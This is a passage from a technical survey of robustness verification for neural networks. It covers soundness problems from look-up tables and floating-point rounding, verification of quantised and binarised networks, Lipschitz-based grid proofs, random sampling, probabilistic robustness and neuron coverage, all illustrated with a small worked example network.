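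Yices was considerably faster than the other three SMT solvers tested. Bitwuzla and Boolector took almost the same time as each other, and Z3 failed to finish most runs. A timeout in a symbolic search may therefore be due to the choice of solver as much as to the difficulty of the network.

### What a look-up table does to soundness

The vowel networks use the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. ReLU only chooses between two linear expressions, but the sigmoid contains an exponential, and Naseer and colleagues point out that no algorithm can decide every formula containing such functions. The ESBMC studies therefore replaced the sigmoid with a table. The 2020 version of the table has 4,000 entries, spaced 0.01 apart, for inputs from −20 to 20. The output is 0 for inputs below −20 and 1 for inputs above 20.

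The solver then checks a slightly different network, whose activation function is a staircase instead of a smooth curve. Sena and colleagues warn that this could produce a false counterexample. Replaying a counterexample on the original network would show whether it is false, and they confirmed theirs in MATLAB. They do not mention that the solver could also produce a false proof, if the original network has a counterexample and the network with the table does not.

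We can produce this error with the example network by treating the whole tent t(u) as an activation function and storing its values in a table with a step of 0.1. The entries at 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 are all zero, so the solver would find a margin of 1 everywhere and report the network as robust, even with k = 50.

A table is harmless if the deployed program uses the same one. Otherwise, we can restore soundness by allowing for the error:

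1. Bound the error of the table. The tent has a slope of at most 1, so rounding u to the nearest entry changes t by at most half a step.
2. Work out how far this error can move the margin.
3. Ask the solver to prove that the margin exceeds that amount, instead of zero.

With a step of 0.1 and k = 50, the possible error in the margin is 50 × 0.05 = 2.5. The margin of 1 is smaller, so the false proof fails. With a step of 0.01 and k = 20, the possible error is 20 × 0.005 = 0.1. The smallest margin in the table is 0.2, so the true margin is at least 0.1 everywhere and the proof is valid.

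Song and colleagues do the first of these steps by choosing the number of entries from the steepest slope of the function. But their accuracy of 0.002 applies to a single neuron, and the errors can add up. If a score combines ten such neurons with weights of size 5, it can be wrong by 10 × 5 × 0.002 = 0.1, and the margin between two such scores can be wrong by 0.2. In a deeper network, errors also carry over from each layer to the next. QNNVerifier's standard assertion requires only that one score exceed another, so the user has to add an allowance for these errors.

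The assume statements that speed up the search can cause the same kind of error. In Sena and colleagues' pseudocode for the sigmoid table, one branch handles every index of 4,000 or more but then assumes the index is at least 4,001, so the checker discards any run where it is exactly 4,000. This may be a misprint that isn't in the program itself, and few inputs would produce that index, but a checker would not warn that it had excluded those runs.

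### Later work

FANNet+ followed in 2023. The promising running times of software model checkers in 2021 did not carry over to networks in general. When Manino, one of the developers of QNNVerifier, and colleagues tested software verifiers in 2025, the verifiers reached no verdict on most of the programs.

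## When is a finite list of input values the whole ball?

A finite list of inputs covers the whole ball if it contains every input in the ball that the device running the network can receive. The definition of local robustness includes infinitely many real-valued points, but the device stores each input in a fixed number of bits, so it can receive only finitely many of them. If we run the network on every input in the list with the device's own arithmetic and the predicted class never changes, we have proved that the network on that device is robust in that ball.

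Suppose a sensor gives the example network 8-bit inputs, each a whole number from 0 to 255 divided by 255. There are 52 such values between 0.4 and 0.6, from 102/255 to 153/255, so the example square contains 52 × 52 = 2,704 inputs. A loop can try them all almost instantly. The network assigns class B to 395 of them, so the device is not robust at ε = 0.1.

The device can be robust where the real-valued network is not. With k = 25.01, the network outputs class B only on a very thin strip around u = 1.05. The closest 8-bit sums, 267/255 (about 1.047) and 268/255 (about 1.051), both lie outside the strip. Class B scores at most 0.976 on all 2,704 inputs, so the device is robust in this square even though the real-valued network is not. If the device computes exactly, robustness over the real-valued box guarantees robustness on the device, because every 8-bit input is also a point in that box.

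The list has to contain the values that reach the network, which may not be the ones the sensor records. If software shrinks a photograph by averaging neighbouring pixels, the network receives values between the 256 brightness levels. Likewise, checking whole-number percentages of noise, as FANNet does, would be a proof only if the noise could never be a fraction of a per cent.

### How quickly the list grows

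| Inputs | Values per coordinate | Inputs in the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Two 8-bit numbers, 0.4 to 0.6 | 52 | 2,704 |
| Two 32-bit floats, 0.4 to 0.6 | about 5 million | about 2.5 × 10^13 |
| 784 8-bit pixels, ε = 1/255 | up to 3 | up to about 10^374 |
| 784 8-bit pixels, ε = 8/255 | up to 17 | up to about 10^965 |

A program that runs the example network a billion times per second could still check every combination of inputs in the second row in about seven hours. A third input with the same range would increase this to about 4,000 years.

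Enumeration is infeasible for images, even at small radii. At ε = 8/255, a pixel can keep its value or move up to eight levels in either direction, which gives 17 values. A black or white pixel can move in only one direction, so it has nine. Even if every pixel in the original image were black or white, the ball around a 28 × 28 grayscale image would contain about 10^748 images.

When ε is below 1/255, or about 0.004, the ball contains only one 8-bit image, the centre. A verifier that works with real numbers may still report a counterexample in the ball, but an 8-bit camera could never produce it.

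Enumeration works well for networks with a single input. To establish the correct answers for their benchmark, Manino and colleagues tested mathematical functions and activation functions on every possible 32-bit input, about 4.3 billion values. They also trained 16 networks to approximate a polynomial and ran each on every 32-bit float from −2 to 3, about 2.2 billion values. Some of these networks had 1,024 hidden neurons, which slows each run but does not increase the number of inputs to test.

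### Solving for the bits of a quantised network

Quantisation reduces the number of bits in a network's weights and signals, often to eight or fewer, so that it runs faster on small devices. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, describe how each neuron then works:

1. It computes a weighted sum of whole numbers and adds a constant.
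2. It divides the result by a power of two and rounds down.
3. It replaces negative results with zero and results above a fixed maximum with that maximum.

The rounding turns each activation function into a step function. Verifiers for ReLU networks rely on each activation function having only two straight pieces, so they become very inefficient when there are many steps. Henzinger and colleagues describe the network as operations on rows of bits, and a solver searches for input bits that produce a different class. The search covers every input in the ball without listing each one, and it reproduces the device's rounding exactly.

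The encoding simplifies an earlier one in three ways. It uses interval bounds on each neuron to remove cases that cannot occur, such as a sum reaching the maximum, and to determine how many bits each sum needs. It also reuses multiplications. For example, once it has computed 3x, it gets 6x by shifting the bits one place to the left.

The test network classifies MNIST digits with 6-bit arithmetic. It has 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and ten outputs. The inputs are whole numbers, so a radius of 1 allows up to three values per pixel. The table shows how many cases the solver decided, either by proof or by counterexample.

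| Radius | Values per pixel | Earlier encoding | With the simplifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 3 | 92 of 99 | 99 of 99 |
| 2 | up to 5 | 20 of 99 | 94 of 99 |
| 3 | up to 7 | 2 of 96 | 71 of 96 |
| 4 | up to 9 | 1 of 97 | 54 of 97 |

The median time for a solved case fell from 47 minutes to 5 seconds. Nearly all the improvement came from the interval bounds and the cases they remove. Without the removal of impossible cases, the solver decided 88 cases in total instead of 318. Dropping either of the other two simplifications reduced that total of 318 by at most three. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, the solver decided 87 per cent of cases at radius 1 and 41 per cent at radius 4.

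Henzinger and colleagues also prove that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard. This suggests that they are harder to verify than real-valued networks, because PSPACE contains NP and most researchers believe it is larger. But the proof uses numbers with exponentially many bits and output conditions more general than "the class stays the same". With 8-bit numbers, local robustness is no harder than NP-complete problems, because one run of the network can confirm a counterexample.

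### Counting the counterexamples in a binarised network

A binarised network restricts weights and signals to 1 and −1, but verifying one is still not easy in general. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input makes such a network output a given one of two classes.

But each neuron's output depends only on how many inputs agree with their weights, because the product of an input and its weight is 1 if they agree and −1 if they don't. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) represents this relationship as a binary decision diagram, which tests one input at a time.

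Take a neuron with three inputs that outputs 1 if at least two of them agree with their weights. After two tests there are three possibilities:

- Both agree, so the answer is yes for either value of the third input. This accounts for two input combinations.
- One agrees, which can happen in two ways, and the answer is yes only if the third also agrees. This accounts for two more.
- Neither agrees, so the answer is no.

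Four of the eight combinations therefore give the output 1. The two ways of reaching one agreement share a single branch of the diagram because what follows is the same. This sharing keeps the diagram small. For "at least 50 of 100", it needs about 2,550 branching points instead of 2^100 combinations. Combining the diagrams of many neurons takes the most computation, but the program can then count the counterexamples exactly without listing them.

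The L-infinity ball is not very useful for black-and-white images. Each pixel either keeps its value or flips, so the ball contains either the centre image alone or every possible image. Zhang and colleagues covered every possible image for some small networks. This took three hours with 36 pixels, or about 69 billion images, and exceeded the eight-hour limit with 64 pixels.

For larger networks, the experiments limited how many pixels could flip, as in the L0 ball. Checking one network with 784 inputs and four hidden layers took an average of 238 seconds when up to six pixels could flip, which allows about 3.2 × 10^14 images. Over eight networks and ten images each, the tool finished all 80 cases at each limit up to four flips, 75 at five, and 48 at six.

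These counts can overstate how fragile a network is, because Zhang and colleagues compare each answer with the true label. For one network with 100 inputs, an average of 45 per cent of the images within four flips were counterexamples, but the network misclassified six of the ten centre images even with no pixels flipped.

Exact counts can also be used to check programs that only estimate them. NPAQ, an earlier tool, should come within a factor of 1.8 of the true count at least 80 per cent of the time. It did so in 89 of 115 cases (77 per cent), which Zhang and colleagues note is below the promised rate, although a shortfall of three cases could easily be chance.

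*On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (Kim and Luedtke, 2025) adds constraints that let integer-programming solvers handle larger perturbations than before within a time limit. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) builds the counting constraints into a solver. For a "robust" verdict, the solver produces a proof that a separate program can check, and a "not robust" verdict comes with a counterexample.

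### When a proof over the real numbers fails on the device

Most neural network verifiers model the network in real arithmetic, but the network usually runs in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this difference can invalidate a proof. They found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims about a network that had not been altered to produce them.

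The example network with k = 50 has the same problem. It gives the point (0.525, 0.525) class B. Over the real numbers, u stays between 1.03 and 1.07 throughout the ball of radius 0.00999997 around that point, so every point in the ball gets class B and the network is robust there. But the C program from the third section outputs class A at x1 = x2 ≈ 0.53499997, which is in the ball. The exact score of B there is about 1.000003, but the program calculates 0.999999 because it stores constants such as 1.05 with a small rounding error.

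Rounding during the calculation also introduces errors. In the standard model of rounding, which *TAO* (2025) sets out, each 32-bit operation has a relative error of at most 2^−24, or about 0.00000006. In a weighted sum of 784 inputs, each term passes through at most 784 roundings, so the total error is at most about 0.000047 times the sum of the absolute values of the terms. If that sum is 100, the result can be wrong by up to 0.0047.

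We can require the margin to exceed the largest possible error over all the layers, as with a look-up table. The rounding bound holds for any order of addition, but it can greatly overestimate the error, especially when large terms cancel.

The order of addition matters because rounding happens after each step. In 32-bit arithmetic, evaluating 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 from left to right gives 0, because 2^24 + 1 rounds back to 2^24. If we subtract before adding the 1, the result is 1. The order depends on the hardware and the software library, and on some devices it varies between runs.

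*No Soundness in the Real World* proves that the interval computed by interval arithmetic contains the device's result if the arithmetic follows the device's order of operations, precision and rounding. If the order is unknown, the interval can miss a result that the device may produce, even when the verifier rounds its bounds outwards. A variable order also undermines enumeration because one input can have several outputs, so trying each input once no longer proves anything about the next run.

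Rounding can even change the shape of an activation function. In the earlier SoftSign example, the output falls when the input rises from 15 to about 15.000003 because the denominator, |x| + 1, is rounded up. Floats just above 16 are twice as far apart as those just below it, so adding 1 to 15.000003 gives about 16.000004.

A proof that relies on the function increasing can fail if the program's output drops as the input rises. A verifier would normally take the output at the upper end of an input interval as the maximum. For inputs from 14 to 15.000003, this gives 0.93749994, but the program outputs a larger value, 0.9375, at 15.

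### How well software verifiers handle floating-point networks

Software verifiers analyse the program itself, including its rounding, so they could in principle avoid these errors. Manino and colleagues tested whether they do in practice. Of the 912 C programs in their benchmark, 201 contain a single mathematical function, activation function or network layer, and the other 711 contain a whole network. The stated property holds in 450 programs and fails in 462. Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per program.

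| Verifier | Correct | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

All the wrong verdicts from CBMC, Pinaka and UAutomizer were false alarms, which a user can detect by replaying the counterexample. PeSCo's ten wrong verdicts are more serious because it reported false properties as proven.

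Many of the false alarms involved C math library functions, such as the exponential, whose code the verifiers did not have. When Manino and colleagues supplied that code from an existing library, nearly all of CBMC's and Pinaka's wrong verdicts on these programs disappeared, and the two tools lost almost no correct ones. The same change let PeSCo and CPAChecker reach verdicts on more programs, but most of the new verdicts were wrong.

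Size was the other obstacle. The average verifier solved 42 per cent of the single-layer programs, but less than 10 per cent of each group of whole networks. It solved 3 per cent of the group with networks that control simulated vehicles and similar systems, which have two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons.

One group of 108 programs comes close to testing local robustness. Each input varies by up to 0.1 around −1.5, so the inputs form an L-infinity ball, and the network's single output must stay below a given limit. These networks have only two to four inputs. CBMC solved 55 of the programs, ESBMC 16 and Pinaka 14, and the other five verifiers solved none. Most of the programs ESBMC solved had the smallest networks, with layers four neurons wide. On wider networks, it found some counterexamples but no proofs.

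Manino and colleagues had to rely on verifiers that reason about real numbers for 125 of the properties listed as true, so a few of these properties could fail in 32-bit arithmetic.

The benchmark has also exposed errors in the verifiers. Manino and colleagues, who help develop ESBMC, ran its older versions on the 912 programs and found 295 wrong verdicts in the version before the 2024 one. The cause was a faulty implementation of k-induction that nobody had noticed until an earlier edition of the benchmark appeared. The 2024 version, shown in the table, gave no wrong verdicts. The 2025 version solved 231 programs but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version solved 114 with no errors.

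## How much of the ball does a partial search cover?

A partial search covers only the inputs it tries, unless something relates the untested inputs to the tested ones. With k = 50, a checker that tried only the nine-point grid from the fourth section (step h = 0.1) would report the network as robust at ε = 0.1, because all nine margins are 1. Halving the step gives 25 points. At four of them u = 1.05 and the margin is −1, so the checker would find the error.

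| Grid step | Points | Points in class B | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 25 | 4 | 16% |
| 0.005 | 1,681 | 217 | 12.9% |

The class B strip covers 15 per cent of the square. On a grid with step h, the values of x1 + x2 are h apart. The strip spans 0.04 in that sum, so any step below 0.04 puts a grid point inside it. But a tester has to know the strip's width to choose that step.

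A finer grid can do worse than a coarse one. With k = 25.01, the strip is only about 0.00003 wide. A grid with a step of 0.05 hits it because four of the grid points lie exactly at u = 1.05. A step of 0.02 gives 121 points but misses the strip, because the nearest values of u are 1.04 and 1.06, where the margin is 0.25. Halving the step avoids this problem because it keeps all the old points.

Random points can land anywhere in the ball. With k = 50, each has a 15 per cent chance of landing in the strip, so the probability that at least one of nine points hits the error is 1 − 0.85^9, or about 77 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent takes 19 points.

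### What turns a grid into a proof

A grid can prove robustness between its points if we know how fast the margin can change. Let L be a number such that the margin never changes by more than L·δ when no coordinate changes by more than δ. Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant. If every point x in the box is within h/2 of some tested point p, then

m(x) ≥ m(p) − L·h/2.

So if the smallest tested margin is above L·h/2, the margin is positive everywhere in the box and the network is robust there.

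In the example network, changing both coordinates by δ changes u by 2δ, and t(u) never changes faster than u. The margin is 1 − k·t(u), so L = 2k. With k = 50, L is 100, and the nine-point grid would need margins above 100 × 0.05 = 5 to prove robustness, but its margins are only 1.

With k = 20, L is 40 and the smallest margin in the square is 0.2. We divide each side into 21 cells of width h = 0.2/21 and test the centres of all 441 cells. L·h/2 is about 0.19, and every tested margin is at least 0.2, so the grid proves robustness. With 20 cells per side the proof narrowly fails, because L·h/2 and the smallest tested margin are both exactly 0.2. Fourteen cells per side happen to work, because no cell centre comes close to the peak of the tent, but we can't know that in advance.

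Equal cells also waste runs where the margin is large, because a point with a margin of 1 covers everything within 1/40 = 0.025 of it. Suppose we start with 8 × 8 cells, and a cell passes if the margin at its centre is above 0.5. Six cells fail. We split each of these into four, and 12 of the 24 smaller cells fail. Splitting those 12 gives 48 cells, which all pass. This takes 64 + 24 + 48 = 136 runs instead of 441.

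### Where L comes from

For a linear margin, L is |w1| + … + |wn|, the same sum that gave the worst corner in the second section. A ReLU network is linear wherever the states of its neurons are fixed, so L is the largest such sum over all the linear pieces in the box. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews the ways to calculate it. Finding L exactly is NP-hard, so most methods look for an upper bound. The grid proof is still valid with an upper bound, but it needs a finer grid.

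The simplest bound multiplies the constants of the layers. For the L-infinity distance, a layer's constant is the largest sum of absolute weights going into any one neuron, and ReLU has a constant of 1. In the example with k = 20, the first layer has constant 1 + 1 = 2. The margin combines the hidden neurons with weights −20, 40 and −20, so its constant is 20 + 40 + 20 = 80. The product is 160, four times the true value. With this bound, the proof needs 81 cells per side, or 6,561 runs.

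A method called Fast-Lip finds which neurons are always on, always off or undecided in the ball, and assumes the worst combination of the undecided ones. At ε = 0.1, all three neurons in the example are undecided. Fast-Lip therefore includes combinations that no input produces, such as the second neuron being on alone, and its bound is 80. With this bound, the proof needs only 41 cells per side. The bound improves in smaller balls, and at ε = 0.02 it equals the true value of 40. At ε = 0.005 no neuron can switch on, so the bound is zero and one run at the centre proves robustness.

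Other methods reduce the slack in different ways:

- SeqLip allows for the fact that the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the direction the next layer stretches most. For wide layers with random, independent weights, this would cut the product by a factor of about π for each pair of neighbouring layers, or about 97 for five layers. Trained layers are not independent, so this is only a rough guide to how loose the product can be.
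- LipSDP solves an optimisation problem that relates the inputs and outputs of all the activation functions. It gives much stronger bounds but takes more computation. Its bound is for the Euclidean distance, and converting it to the L-infinity distance multiplies it by up to √n, which is 28 for a 784-pixel image.
- LipMIP calculates L exactly for ReLU networks by letting an integer-programming solver choose the state of each neuron. A solver that can do this for a given network could probably decide robustness directly, without a grid.

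Even overestimating the Lipschitz constant of a single activation function can loosen the bound. Luo and colleagues show that the sigmoid's constant is 1/4, while an earlier paper used 1. In a network with three sigmoid layers, using 1 would by itself make the product of the layers' constants 64 times too large.

CLEVER, by contrast, samples gradients in the ball and extrapolates from the largest ones. It works on large networks, but its estimate of L can be too low, so it doesn't give a proof. In the example, the gradient is zero on 70 per cent of the square, so ten random gradients are all zero about 3 per cent of the time. The estimate would then be L = 0, and any grid would appear to give a proof.

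We can also train a network to have a small L. Spectral normalisation, for instance, divides each layer's weights by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector, so the layer's Euclidean constant is at most 1. The network is robust at every radius below m(x0)/L, so if L is small enough, one run at the centre may prove robustness within a useful radius. For the example with k = 50, this bound is 1/100 = 0.01, and the true radius is 0.015. Luo and colleagues note that keeping L small often reduces the range of functions the network can represent.

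### How the grid grows with dimension

A ten-dimensional grid with 21 cells per side has 21^10, or about 1.7 × 10^13, cells. Testing one point per cell takes nearly five hours at a billion runs per second. For a 784-pixel image, the number of cells exceeds 10^1036.

These counts assume that L stays at 40, but L usually grows with the number of inputs. If the margin depended on the sum of ten inputs the way it now depends on the sum of two, L would be 200. The proof would then need 101 cells per side, or about 10^20 points, and checking them at the same speed would take 3,500 years.

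The slack in L also increases the number of runs much more in higher dimensions. Using L = 160 instead of 40 multiplies the number of runs by about 15 in two dimensions and by about 730,000 in ten.

### What random points establish

Random sampling gives a weaker result, but the number of points it needs doesn't depend on the dimension. If a share p of the box is misclassified, n independent random points all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, because ln 20 is about 3. So if all n points pass, we can be 95 per cent confident that the misclassified share is at most about 3/n. For a thousand points, that limit is about 0.3 per cent, whether the input has two coordinates or 784.

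When the number of passes n is small, we find the upper limit p on the failing share by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 exactly. For nine passes, the limit is about 28 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, so the failing share could still be the 15 per cent in the example.

The points have to be random and chosen after training. In the second section we built a network to pass a given list of a thousand points, so passing that list is no evidence of how much of the ball it fails on. The confidence level also applies to only one ball at a time. If we calculate such a bound for 1,000 images, up to 50 of the bounds could be wrong on average.

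If some points fail, we can estimate the failing share instead. QuanDA, the sampling tool in Naseer's thesis, uses Hoeffding's inequality. Under this inequality, the average of n independent results between 0 and 1 differs from its expected value by t or more with probability at most 2e^(−2nt²). To keep the error below one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence, n must be at least 18,445. If that many random points all passed, the 3/n rule would bound the failing share at 0.016 per cent, so Hoeffding's inequality requires more points than necessary when failures are rare.

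The inequality limits only the sampling error. QuanDA estimates probabilities one layer at a time, and its formulas appear to combine the neurons of a layer as if they varied independently. In the example with k = 20, treating them as independent would assign at least 17 per cent of the square to class B, although the network assigns no input to that class. Repeating the calculation more times would not remove this error.

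### Why a small failing share does not stop an attacker

An attacker searches for the worst point rather than choosing points at random. For the linear image classifier from the second section, with a margin of 0.5 at the centre and ε = 0.1, computing one gradient is enough to find the worst corner, where the margin is 0.5 − 1.568 = −1.068.

Under random noise, most of the changes cancel. The total change in the margin has a standard deviation of about 0.03, and by Hoeffding's inequality it reaches −0.5 with probability below 5 × 10^−18. A tester who drew a billion random points every second for years would probably never see an error.

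Real networks behave similarly. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares training methods on 229 models, using both random noise and attacks. The table gives its results for a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The noise columns show how often the network stays correct on images it classifies correctly without noise. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks, and its column covers all test images.

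| Training | Accuracy without noise | Uniform noise, radius 0.03 | Uniform noise, radius 0.12 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 0% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 46.3% |

After standard training, the network was right on 97.6 per cent of the noisy copies at radius 0.03, but its accuracy under attack was zero. Training with random noise raised its accuracy on noisy copies but not its accuracy under attack.

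Another method trains on the worst of several random perturbations of each image. The resulting network kept 42 per cent accuracy under a 10-step gradient attack and 33 per cent under a 20-step version, but a different attack reduced its accuracy to zero.

### Probabilistic robustness

When no attacker is searching for errors, it may be acceptable for a network to fail on a small share of inputs. Probabilistic robustness requires the network to be correct with at least a set probability when its input is changed at random. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) proposed an early version for this setting in *Robustness of Neural Networks*. They draw pairs of nearby inputs from the distribution of inputs the network receives in use, and require that the outputs usually differ by no more than a fixed multiple of the distance between the inputs.

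They also note that plain random sampling is very unlikely to hit a rare failure. Their algorithm first uses a sound analysis to find regions that contain every possible violation, then samples only inside those regions and scales the result down. They had not yet tested it on real networks, but the example shows the benefit. With k = 25.01, about 1 in 8,300 points fails, so a thousand random points have only an 11 per cent chance of including an error. Suppose an analysis proves that class B is possible only for u between 1.049 and 1.051. That band covers 0.75 per cent of the square, and about 1.6 per cent of the band fails. A thousand random points in the band would include about 16 errors, and multiplying the two percentages gives the correct failure rate for the whole square, 0.012 per cent.

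The result depends on the noise we assume. Zhang and colleagues found that the ResNet-18 with standard training still classified 62 per cent of noisy copies correctly under uniform noise of radius 0.1, but only 44 per cent under Gaussian noise with the same setting.

It also depends on how large a failing share we tolerate. At radius 0.03, 89.8 per cent of the correctly classified images had a failing share of at most 1 per cent, and 95.0 per cent had one of at most 10 per cent. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) warns that such scores rise when researchers choose a larger tolerated share κ or a larger significance level α, the error rate they allow in the statistical test. It derives a lower bound on the average probability of a correct answer:

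(1 − κ)·(s − α)/(1 + α),

where s is the share of inputs that pass the test. For example, a score of 95 per cent with κ = 0.1 and α = 0.05 guarantees only 77 per cent. A score of 90 per cent with both set to 0.01 guarantees 87 per cent, so the lower score is the stronger result.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods. But they count only images that the network classifies correctly without noise, and adversarial training leaves fewer of those. Multiplying the noise scores by the accuracy without noise gives the share of all noisy copies that the network gets right. At radius 0.03, this share is about 84 per cent after adversarial training, compared with 93 per cent after either standard training or training with random noise. At radius 0.12, adversarial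 training does better, with 80 per cent compared with 66 per cent after training with random noise and 45 per cent after standard training.

They are right to exclude misclassified images from a robustness score, since an image that is still misclassified under noise should not count as robust. They found that an earlier study's code had included such images, and corrected this in their own comparison. But someone deciding which network to deploy also needs to know how many images each one misclassifies without noise.

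Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, average over a whole data set. They add Gaussian noise repeatedly, measure the error each time, and report a level that the error stays below with 95 per cent probability. The method needs no access to the weights. But a single error level for 1,000 MNIST digits can hide a few that fail often. Gaussian noise also has no maximum size, so some perturbed inputs fall outside any given ball.

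A model checker can also calculate probabilities without sampling. Naseer replaced nuXmv with Storm, a probabilistic model checker, and analysed a leukaemia classifier. With relative noise in steps of 1 per cent, the probability of a correct answer was 1 up to the classifier's tolerance of 11 per cent and about 0.98 under larger noise. These probabilities cover only the listed noise values, so they don't measure the share of the box that is classified correctly.

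When she added L-infinity noise to the normalised inputs, the tolerance was smaller than 0.01, the finest step in the model, so the grid was too coarse to measure it.

### Holding some inputs fixed

If we fix some inputs and let a solver vary the rest, a proof covers only a slice of the box. FANNet+ works this way when it samples some inputs and leaves the others free. In the example with k = 50, fixing x2 at 0.42 leaves a line on which u never exceeds 1.02 and the margin is at least 0.5. The proof covers infinitely many points, but the line has zero area. The result also doesn't extend to every other value of x2, since the line at x2 = 0.5 crosses the class B strip.

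Searching a slice can be enough if the fixed inputs can't change. For example, Naseer and colleagues held the discrete attributes fixed in the heart-disease network from the fourth section. If those attributes are always recorded correctly, the result covers every error that can occur within the noise range.

Varying one input at a time misses errors that need several changes at once. At ε = 0.02, changing only x1 or only x2 never takes u above 1.02, so both checks return "robust". But at the corner (0.52, 0.52), u is 1.04 and the network outputs class B. Checks on single inputs would put the robustness radius at 0.03, twice its true value. With many inputs, the overestimate can be far larger, as in the linear image classifier above.

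The grid argument also works for slices. With k = 20, changing x2 by δ changes the margin by at most 20δ. If we cut the range of x2 into 11 cells and fix x2 at the centre of each, every point of the square is within 0.0091 of a slice in the x2 direction. Over that distance the margin can fall by at most 20 × 0.0091 = 0.182, so we use the solver to prove that the margin exceeds 0.182 on each of the 11 slices. Since the margin is never below 0.2, all 11 proofs succeed, and together they show that the margin is positive across the whole square.

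This replaces 441 runs of the network with 11 solver calls. The number of slices still grows exponentially with the number of fixed inputs. If the network had ten inputs and we left one free, we would need a nine-dimensional grid of lines.

### Neuron coverage

Software testers often measure how much of a program their tests exercise, and neuron coverage applies the same idea to networks. In their 2019 study with ESBMC, Sena and colleagues used four criteria adapted from a coverage rule for safety-critical software. Each criterion compares two input images and looks at a neuron in one layer and a neuron in the next:

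- **Sign-sign:** the neuron in the earlier layer is the only one in its layer to change sign, and the neuron in the next layer also changes sign.
- **Distance-sign:** no neuron in the earlier layer changes sign, but their values move by at least a set distance, and the neuron in the next layer changes sign.
- **Sign-value:** the neuron in the earlier layer is the only one in its layer to change sign, and the neuron in the next layer keeps its sign but changes in value by a set amount.
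- **Distance-value:** the earlier layer moves without any sign changes, and the neuron in the next layer changes in value without changing sign.

Sena and colleagues wrote each criterion as an assertion that a set of images covers at least 80 per cent of the network's neurons. Checking the 200 images used to train their vowel network took about 20 minutes on average, and the images fell short of 80 per cent on all four criteria.

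All the images in this check are fixed, so the model checker only does arithmetic on known inputs and doesn't search a ball around any of them. The result applies only to those images, not to the inputs between them.

Their worked example shows that a pair of images can cover neurons without revealing an error. Between a clean U and a noisy one, one neuron changes sign in each of the three layers, so the pair covers 3 of the 14 neurons, or 21 per cent, by the sign-sign criterion. The output neuron with the highest value is the same for both images, so the class doesn't change.

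Full coverage doesn't rule out errors either. In the example network with k = 50, all three neurons are off at (0.4, 0.4) and on at (0.6, 0.6). These two tests cover both states of every neuron, and the network outputs class A both times. A stricter criterion requires a test for each of the four on-off combinations that occur in the square. Four points with u = 0.8, 1.02, 1.08 and 1.2 meet it, and the network still outputs class A for all of them.

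A network can be robust even when coverage is low. At ε = 0.005, no input in the ball around (0.5, 0.5) switches on any neuron, so no set of tests from that ball could meet a target of switching on 80 per cent of the neurons. The network is still robust throughout the ball.

Coverage could still be statistically related to robustness in trained networks, but we can't tell from the 2019 study, because Sena and colleagues did not compare networks or test sets with different coverage. Their image set fell short of the coverage target and ESBMC found adversarial examples, but they suspect that the network was easy to fool because they trained it on only 200 images.

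## How do model checkers compare with verifiers built for neural networks?

Like symbolic model checkers, verifiers built for neural networks prove robustness over the whole ball, but they handle much larger networks. The leading ones first find linear bounds on the margin, which takes little computation, and split the problem into cases only where those bounds are too loose to prove robustness.

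### A linear bound on one neuron

Suppose a neuron computes h = ReLU(z) and its input z lies between a and b. If a and b have the same sign, the neuron is always on or always off, and h is linear. If a is negative and b is positive, two lines enclose the graph:

h ≤ b·(z − a)/(b − a)

h ≥ α·z, for any α from 0 to 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, and the lower line passes through its bend at zero.

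In the example square, the first neuron's input, u − 1.01, runs from −0.21 to 0.19. The upper line is therefore h1 ≤ 0.475·(u − 0.8). It is exact at both ends, but at u = 1.01, where the neuron outputs zero, it allows values up to about 0.1.

To bound the margin, the verifier works backwards from the output and replaces each neuron with one of its lines. For an upper limit on t = h1 − 2·h2 + h3, it uses the upper lines of h1 and h3. It uses the lower line of h2, because that neuron has a negative weight:

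t ≤ 0.475·(u − 0.8) + 0.275·(u − 0.8) − 2α·(u − 1.05)

The right-hand side is linear in the inputs, so it is largest at a corner of the box. With α = 0, the limit is 0.30. For k = 20 this gives a margin of at least −5, the same as interval arithmetic. With α = 0.375, the terms in u cancel and the limit falls to 0.1875, so the margin is at least −2.75. This bound is tighter because the lines account for all three neurons depending on the same u, but it is still negative, so it doesn't prove robustness. On smaller balls the gain is modest. Linear bounds prove this network robust at radii up to just under 0.034, compared with 0.03 for intervals.

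### Branching until the bounds suffice

The verifier now splits on a neuron whose state is undecided. We take the second one, which switches on at u = 1.05:

- **Off:** u is at most 1.05, so the third neuron is off too and h1 is at most 0.04. The margin is at least 1 − 20 × 0.04 = 0.2.
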